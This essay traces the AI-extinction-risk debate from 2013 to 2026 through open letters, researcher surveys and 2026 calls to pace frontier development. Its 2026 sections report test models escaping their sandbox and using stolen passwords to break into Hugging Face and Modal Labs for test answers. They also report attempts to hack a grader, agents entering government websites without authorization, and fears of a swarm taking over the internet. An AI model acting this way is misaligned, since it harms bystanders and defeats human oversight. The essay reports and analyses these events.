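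A shorter lead time would make the change less dramatic, but the example still shows why it is risky to wait for experts to shorten their forecasts before starting work. If preparation takes decades and forecasts can fall by decades within a few years, there may not be enough time left to prepare once they fall.

The argument comparing digital and biological intelligence was newer than the facts it relied on. Most of the other arguments had been in print since 2014 or earlier, and Bengio said he had known of such arguments but had not weighed them. The people who warned early deserve some credit for this, but language models did not prove them right about loss of control, since GPT-4 had not escaped anyone's control and was too weak to try seriously.

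### Two public statements

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on March 22, 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute's 2015 letter had not proposed a pause or a moratorium. The 2023 letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which Brookings quoted in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

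Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so to sign. Brown counted more than 27,000 names by early May, but no leading laboratory paused. Bengio, Russell and Marcus signed too, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. Marcus had said in 2018 that a loss of control any time soon was unlikely, and he still denied that the models understood much, so signing did not imply a belief that superintelligence was near. Hinton did not sign. He thought that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect companies and countries to stop while they were competing.

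The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk on May 30. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, had been the first to suggest a one-sentence statement. People who disagreed about dates and remedies could sign it, as they could the mild letter of 2015, but unlike that letter it mentioned extinction explicitly.

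More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. In 2018 Hinton had ranked nuclear war and an engineered virus as far greater dangers than AI, but the statement he signed listed AI beside both. Horvitz and Selman also signed, fourteen years after reporting their panel's skepticism about loss of control. So did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

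Critics suspected the executives of seeking favorable regulation. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A large company can afford to comply with licensing rules that might keep smaller competitors out of the market. Talk of extinction also advertises a product as immensely powerful, and it can distract from the harm the product already does. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, objected that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies involved.

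This is a good reason to give the executives' signatures less weight, though their worry predates 2023. AI Impacts quotes Amodei on the fear that AI could destroy humanity. In 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, he said he could see no "reason in principle why that couldn't happen". The suspicion hardly applies to Hinton, who had given up his job to speak, or to Bengio, who had stayed at a university when most of his peers went to companies. The statement also didn't propose a license or any other rule, and its main defect as a guide to policy was that it didn't recommend any action.

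### What a famous convert proves

In January 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* assured readers that genuine AI researchers were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The magazine had consulted Bengio, among other researchers. After 2023, nobody could honestly make that argument, because the worry, mistaken or not, was no longer held mainly by people who did not understand the technology.

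A change of mind is also better evidence than a settled opinion, especially when the person has something to lose by it. Hinton told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work, which people seldom say for effect. He and Bengio both had strong professional reasons to keep believing that their work was harmless.

But their expertise is more relevant to some parts of the question than to others. They know how neural networks learn, so their surprise at GPT-4 is good evidence that progress had been faster than the field expected. It is weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, since both had just been badly wrong about dates, and Hinton's range of one year to 100 rules out very little. Their change of mind is even weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control, because Hinton already believed it probably would when he thought it was 55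 years away.

Famous converts are also a selected sample, because newspapers seldom report that a pioneer has kept the same view. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, looked at the same programs without becoming alarmed. Hinton acknowledged at a conference covered in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* that people whose opinions he respected had very different beliefs from his. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, Bengio thought that people exaggerated the division and that he and LeCun differed over the time frame. Hinton and Bengio also didn't reach their views independently, since they have worked together and compared notes for decades.

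AI Impacts quotes Bengio as saying that if experts disagree, "it means we don't know" whether AI could be dangerous, and that people must therefore protect themselves. This argument does not require anyone to trust him over LeCun, and it is a sensible answer to anyone who wants to wait for agreement. Like Horvitz's case for insurance, it does not settle how much protection is needed.

The researchers who changed their minds had even less of an answer to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Bengio later began a research program on AI that would be "safe by design", which made him more hopeful, according to The Singju Post. Hinton had no such plan in May 2023, and said he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to offer. Ng had said something similar eight years earlier and concluded that he should work on something else. Hinton instead wanted people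 to get together and think hard about whether a solution existed.

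## 2013 to 2026: what surveys of AI researchers show

Ng spoke in 2015 as one of "those of us shipping AI technology", and Naam contrasted worried celebrities with "actual AI researchers". Both implied that people who knew the technology thought it was premature to worry about AI. They were right that most researchers expected human-level AI to be decades away, but wrong to suggest that researchers saw no problem. Most of those surveyed in 2016 thought there was one, although few thought it more urgent than other work in AI.

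### Polls from 1972 to 2013

Specialists disagreed about the danger of AI long before Bostrom wrote about it. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom, who reprint Michie's figures, also obtained unpublished votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth. The audience included every surviving participant in the 1956 meeting. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said in more than 50 years and 50 said never. When Brooks and Ng put dangerous AI centuries away less than a decade later, their view was not far from what these specialists had said.

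Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012–13 gave a much earlier date, with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, but the result depended heavily on whom they asked.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Even chance by | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
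| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the general-intelligence conferences, who had gathered because they wanted to build generally intelligent machines, supplied 42 percent of the answers. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the events that the first two groups attended. The other two groups, who mostly did ordinary technical work, expected such machines later and thought catastrophe much less likely. Still, 8 percent is a high probability of existential catastrophe for a field's most-cited researchers to give.

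Some skeptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed away for the same reason, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three then responded. Two of them belonged to the group of most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. This is mildly reassuring, but two answers are far too few to settle the matter.

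### Etzioni's one question

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni. Fellows are researchers with a long record of important work in AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41 percent:

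- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- never: 25 percent

Etzioni published the result that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5 percent of the fellows who responded agreed with him, including those who answered "never".

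Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked respondents when they expected superintelligent AI, not whether they considered it a threat, and had treated a late date as a lack of concern. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about AI, had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as someone who saw no danger. Dafoe and Russell suggested that "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable" would have been an equally good headline. They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

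They also objected to Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They pointed out that an engineer who studies how a nuclear plant might melt down has not forgotten that the plant produces cheap electricity.

In his reply on November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about risk by data and that his article had offered some, but he did not respond to the complaint that his data were about dates. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

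Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, but their evidence was weak. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Only 29 of those authors replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. "On balance bad" also covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

Etzioni's survey shows how remote superintelligence seemed to senior researchers a year after Ng's remark. A quarter of them thought it would never come, and none expected it within ten years. It had not arrived when those ten years ended in March 2026.

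### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace has led a series of surveys that repeat the same questions to track changes in opinion. The first, in 2016, went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded. The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences and got 738 responses (17 percent). The 2023 survey added four more conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses (15 percent).

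Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The larger pool in 2023 could have distorted the comparison, but respondents from the two original conferences answered much as everyone else did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three rounds. Slate Star Codex gives the full answers to the 2016 question about Russell's argument.

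| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is "very important" or "among the most important" in the field | 39% | more than half | 54% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

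Respondents said how much society should prioritize safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so the standard of comparison rose over time. Very few people worked on safety in 2016 and many more did in 2023, yet a larger share of researchers in 2023 thought safety research should have higher priority.

Only 167 people answered that question in 2016, so it is worth checking that the change is not an accident of who happened to get the question. For a share *p* of *n* people,

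standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is about 4 percentage points for 2016 and just over 1 point for 2023. The 21-point rise is about five times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large. The 2-point rise between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance.

Nearly all of this increase in support for safety research happened before ChatGPT, and before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in public. Over the same six years, the expected date of human-level machines moved by only one year, so a belief that they would arrive sooner does not explain the increase. This fits Alexander's 2015 view that the two camps differed less about dates than about when to prepare. After ChatGPT, the expected date moved thirteen years earlier, while support for safety research hardly changed.

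The group of respondents changed between surveys, however. Machine learning grew very quickly, and many researchers who were publishing in 2022 had not published in 2016. Some of the change in answers probably came from new people entering the field with different views. The definition of safety research was also broad enough to include work on any risk from AI systems, so a researcher who wanted safer self-driving cars could ask for more of it without thinking about superintelligence.

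The question about Russell's argument is closer to the original dispute. Respondents read a summary of his warning about incomplete objectives and then said whether they thought the problem was real and important. In 2016, 11 percent said it was not real and 19 percent said it was real but unimportant. The other 70 percent thought it was at least moderately important.

Grace's team then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem *today*, compared with other problems in AI. This is the question closest to Ng's claim, and in 2016 roughly six in ten respondents said the work was less valuable. They accepted the problem but thought it could wait. In 2023, respondents rated the problem as more urgent and more difficult than in 2016, but Grace and colleagues report that they still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. On timing alone, then, Ng was closer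 to the majority than his critics were.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent throughout. The average fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The publicity of 2023 apparently did not make the typical researcher more afraid of extinction. Researchers had become less optimistic between 2016 and 2022, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved.

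Most researchers also shared the complaint that outsiders misunderstand AI. In 2023, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. But 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so many of those who thought the public misunderstood AI were evidently somewhat worried themselves.

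Respondents worried about both near and distant harms, which some critics of the long-term worry had treated as competing concerns. The spread of false information worried the most respondents, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But each of the eleven scenarios drew that level of concern from more than 30 percent, including AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful.

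### How much the dates depend on the wording

The date of 2047 is the best-known result of the 2023 survey and one of the least dependable. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks.

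If preparation takes 30 years, roughly Muehlhauser's guess, then by Russell's subtraction the latest safe start is 2017 based on the survey's answer about tasks, or 2086 based on its answer about occupations. People can therefore cite the same survey to argue for starting at once or for waiting two generations.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which they would give a 50 percent chance, and others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50 percent chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. The published date combines both groups' answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that analysts also have to use judgment in choosing how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to average the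 curves.

Individual researchers also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In the 2016 answers, Slate Star Codex reported, several experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20 percent chance by 2100. Ng's "hundreds of years" and Legg's mid-2020s both had some support among researchers.

Results from different surveys can't be combined into a trend either. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than Grace's, which was doing everything better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, mistakenly pairs Müller and Bostrom's definition with Grace's results.

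The 2047 date may be badly off, but the comparison between 2022 and 2023 is much more reliable because any bias in the wording was the same both times. Among people who answered in the same format, the shift to earlier dates was too large to be due to chance.

### Who answered, and what they meant by 5 percent

In 2023, 85 percent of the people Grace's team contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had led one of the safety projects Musk funded, raises a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argues that simply asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

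In *FAQ*, a 2025 defense of the survey's methods, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered everyone payment. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Some groups responded less often than others. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely to take part as the average person. They expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation made the results less alarming.

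Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of machines smarter than people. Concern about such machines can hardly have drawn them to the survey, yet their median probability of extinction or something similar was also 5 percent. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, but the result also means that much of the field was guessing about a subject it had barely considered.

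Even if nobody who ignored the survey would have given an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance, nearly 1,600 respondents did, about one in twelve of everyone contacted. That is enough to refute the claim that real AI researchers don't worry about this, but not to show that most of them do.

Dietterich's objection is harder to dismiss, because the answers show signs of guesswork. Grace's team asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen *because people could not control AI*. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But its median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first, seemingly because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

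"Superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, gave much lower numbers. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among AI experts. Superforecasters know less about AI than the experts do but more about prediction, and neither group has had a similar case to learn from. It seems safest to read "5 percent" as meaning that a researcher would not rule out such an outcome.

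### Ten years after the Mars remark

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) put Ng's claim to AI experts almost word for word. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42 percent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

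In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two shares add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of respondents agreed with both statements. These views can be consistent, since a person can think AGI is remote and still expect weaker systems to cause a catastrophe. But the overlap shows how much responses depend on whether the question mentions how far off AGI is.

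Field found that skeptical beliefs tended to go together. People who thought the risks overstated were also likely to think that AI systems would remain tools without goals of their own, and that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Those people also knew less about safety research. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, ten years after Bostrom's book had made it half of his argument. (Field's abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

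Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement with them. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included a small group of safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program where Field did the study, who naturally knew the terms and took the risks seriously.

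Field also ran a small experiment that counts against the explanation. Each participant read a short passage. Some read Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, and others read a news article that did not mention AGI. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages changed opinions by much more than chance would. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, though. Bengio, for example, took years to be persuaded by arguments he had already heard.

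After a decade of larger networks, most academics still accepted Ng's premise that human-level AI would need new methods. Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash* that, in a 2025 AAAI survey with 475 respondents, more than three-quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it.

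The heads of AI companies disagreed, and Barfield quotes Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, who suspected them of trying to justify their investments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI's future at Cambridge, offered the less cynical explanation that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join companies investing in them. If so, surveys of academics will show more skepticism than surveys of company staff, even if everyone answers honestly.

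Interviews from August and September 2025 support this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth, but 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. Twenty-five selected researchers can't represent the whole field, but in Grace's much larger surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

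### Forecasts that events overtook

AI's founders expected too much too soon. Recent surveys contain some large mistakes in the other direction. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the more doubtful quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them on September 8, 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

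The institute's panel of experts also underestimated AI at programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert had expected. The problems change from one quarter to the next, so a later set might prove harder.

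These misses are a reason to expect AI sooner than the surveys suggest, though not a decisive one. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easier to train AI on them than on most human work. A researcher who expected AI to prove theorems later than it did could therefore still be right about when it will be able to do a job like nursing.

Experts have revised their forecasts only slowly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the same panel, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, made forecasts about a version of AGI limited to non-physical work. Such a system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gives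 an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected date is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. Grace's respondents had given a 50 percent chance by 2047 for machines that could do physical work too, so the 2026 panel was, if anything, more cautious.

Researchers have changed their minds more about what to do. In 2023, Grace's team asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced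 systems. The two questions differ too much to measure the change precisely.

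## 2023 to 2026: calls to slow down, and the researchers who reject them

In 2015 both sides treated the arrival of dangerous AI as something to forecast, and they argued about how far in advance people should start preparing. By 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted to be able to delay its arrival. By Russell's subtraction, a delay would give people who started too late more time to prepare.

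Someone who supported safety research in 2015 could reasonably oppose a slowdown in 2026, because slowing AI has far greater downsides than starting that research did. The 37 grants of 2015 came to about $7 million and delayed nobody's product, whereas a slowdown would delay AI's benefits along with its dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for a slowdown but also recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

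### What AI could do by 2026

Ng's evidence in 2015 was that translation programs were poor and that a computer probably couldn't dial a phone number if the caller corrected it halfway through. In 2017 his rule of thumb was that AI could automate a task if a person could do it with a second of thought.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize Problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians had failed to solve it despite years of work.

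Software changed as much. The computer scientist Cal Newport notes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that millions of developers now work every day with AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own. Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's own software, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The change in software matters more to the dispute than the mathematics, because Good's intelligence explosion begins with machines that help design their successors.

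### The Hugging Face breach and the July letter

Anthropic drew that conclusion itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported on June 4 that the company wanted a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wanted a longer delay and proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would put off superintelligence until 2040.

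An incident that came to light on July 21 alarmed the industry. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Two models, one newly released and one a research prototype, escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the open internet. They then used stolen passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the answers to the test were there. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

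This was reward hacking, the problem Alexander had picked out in 2015 and Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. Training had made the models pursue a high score, and stealing the answers was a way to get one. In 2016 such faults spoiled video games and toy experiments, but ten years later one of them led to a crime against a bystander.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He said OpenAI had paused its own training and that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

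A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

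In the text that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

They asked for government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both will then race, even though both would be better off if they both went slowly. They can avoid this if each can check what the other is doing and cheating carries a penalty. No such checks existed in July 2026, either between companies or between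 countries.

The comparison slightly overstates how helpless the companies were. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks by itself, but this doesn't show whether it could stop for a year.

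### September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that he was leaving because the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

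Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. This is a personal estimate, and Grace's surveys give reason to be wary of such numbers, but Hubinger was responsible for the work meant to prevent that outcome.

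Public concern about AI rose. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll dated September 9 in which 64 percent of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. One commentator saw a year's worth of change in attitudes in a week. The polling firm is aligned with the Democratic Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions, so the increase is more informative than the figure itself.

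Amodei published his essay the following weekend and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded them. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

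He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
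3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step supplies the checking that companies in a prisoner's dilemma lack. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on September 20, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become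 more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants prepare. OpenAI conceded that nobody could yet make one as rigorous for AI.

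Training resumed on October 1 after an eleven-day pause. The pause was too short to change anyone's timeline but long enough to add safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to make the audits independent and to guard against models gaining unauthorized access to systems. It also reports that Trump planned a ten-person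 board to oversee AI safety.

These terms address how carefully companies build AI, but not how fast. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same meeting, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, an administration averse to regulation had accepted that AI companies need safety audits. In 2016 the White House had concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

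Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would impose speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June his own company had raised the idea of a coordinated temporary pause.

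### Was a pause premature in 2023?

Amodei argues for slowing down, but he thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in 2023 was premature. In his view it "made little sense" then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, or deceive or cheat much. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

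This is close to what Ng said about Mars, and it comes from a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. The two positions are compatible if the best time for research differs from the best time for a delay. Research on weak systems took few resources in 2016 and taught people something. A delay has serious drawbacks, so it makes sense to delay when each extra month teaches the most. Amodei thinks that time is now, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Ord and Hanson had reasoned in much the same way about research.

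Amodei's argument shows that 2023 was a poor time to slow down, but not that it was too early to prepare for a slowdown. The signatories of the July letter complained that the world had no tools for pacing AI, and such tools take time to develop. Somebody has to work out how to verify what happens inside a data center, and governments have to negotiate who will do the checking. Starting this work in 2023 would not have required a pause, only the belief that people might one day want one, and it would have allowed three years of progress by the summer of 2026.

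### Ng's odds

Ng had not changed his mind. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was roughly one in 10 million. The median researcher in Grace's survey that year gave an extremely bad outcome a probability 500,000 times as high as Ng's figure, and the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a probability about 38,000 times as high.

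A number that small can't come from a belief that advanced AI is distant. In March 2026 Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reported his view that AI capable of the full range of human intellectual tasks was still decades off. Suppose he gives it only an even chance of arriving within the century. Then

chance of extinction = chance that such AI arrives × chance that it then kills everyone

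and for the answer to be one in 10 million, the last term has to be one in 5 million. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from confidence that human-level AI would be safe. Ng began in 2015 by saying that the danger was too far off to work on. His odds amount to saying that there is hardly any danger at all, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

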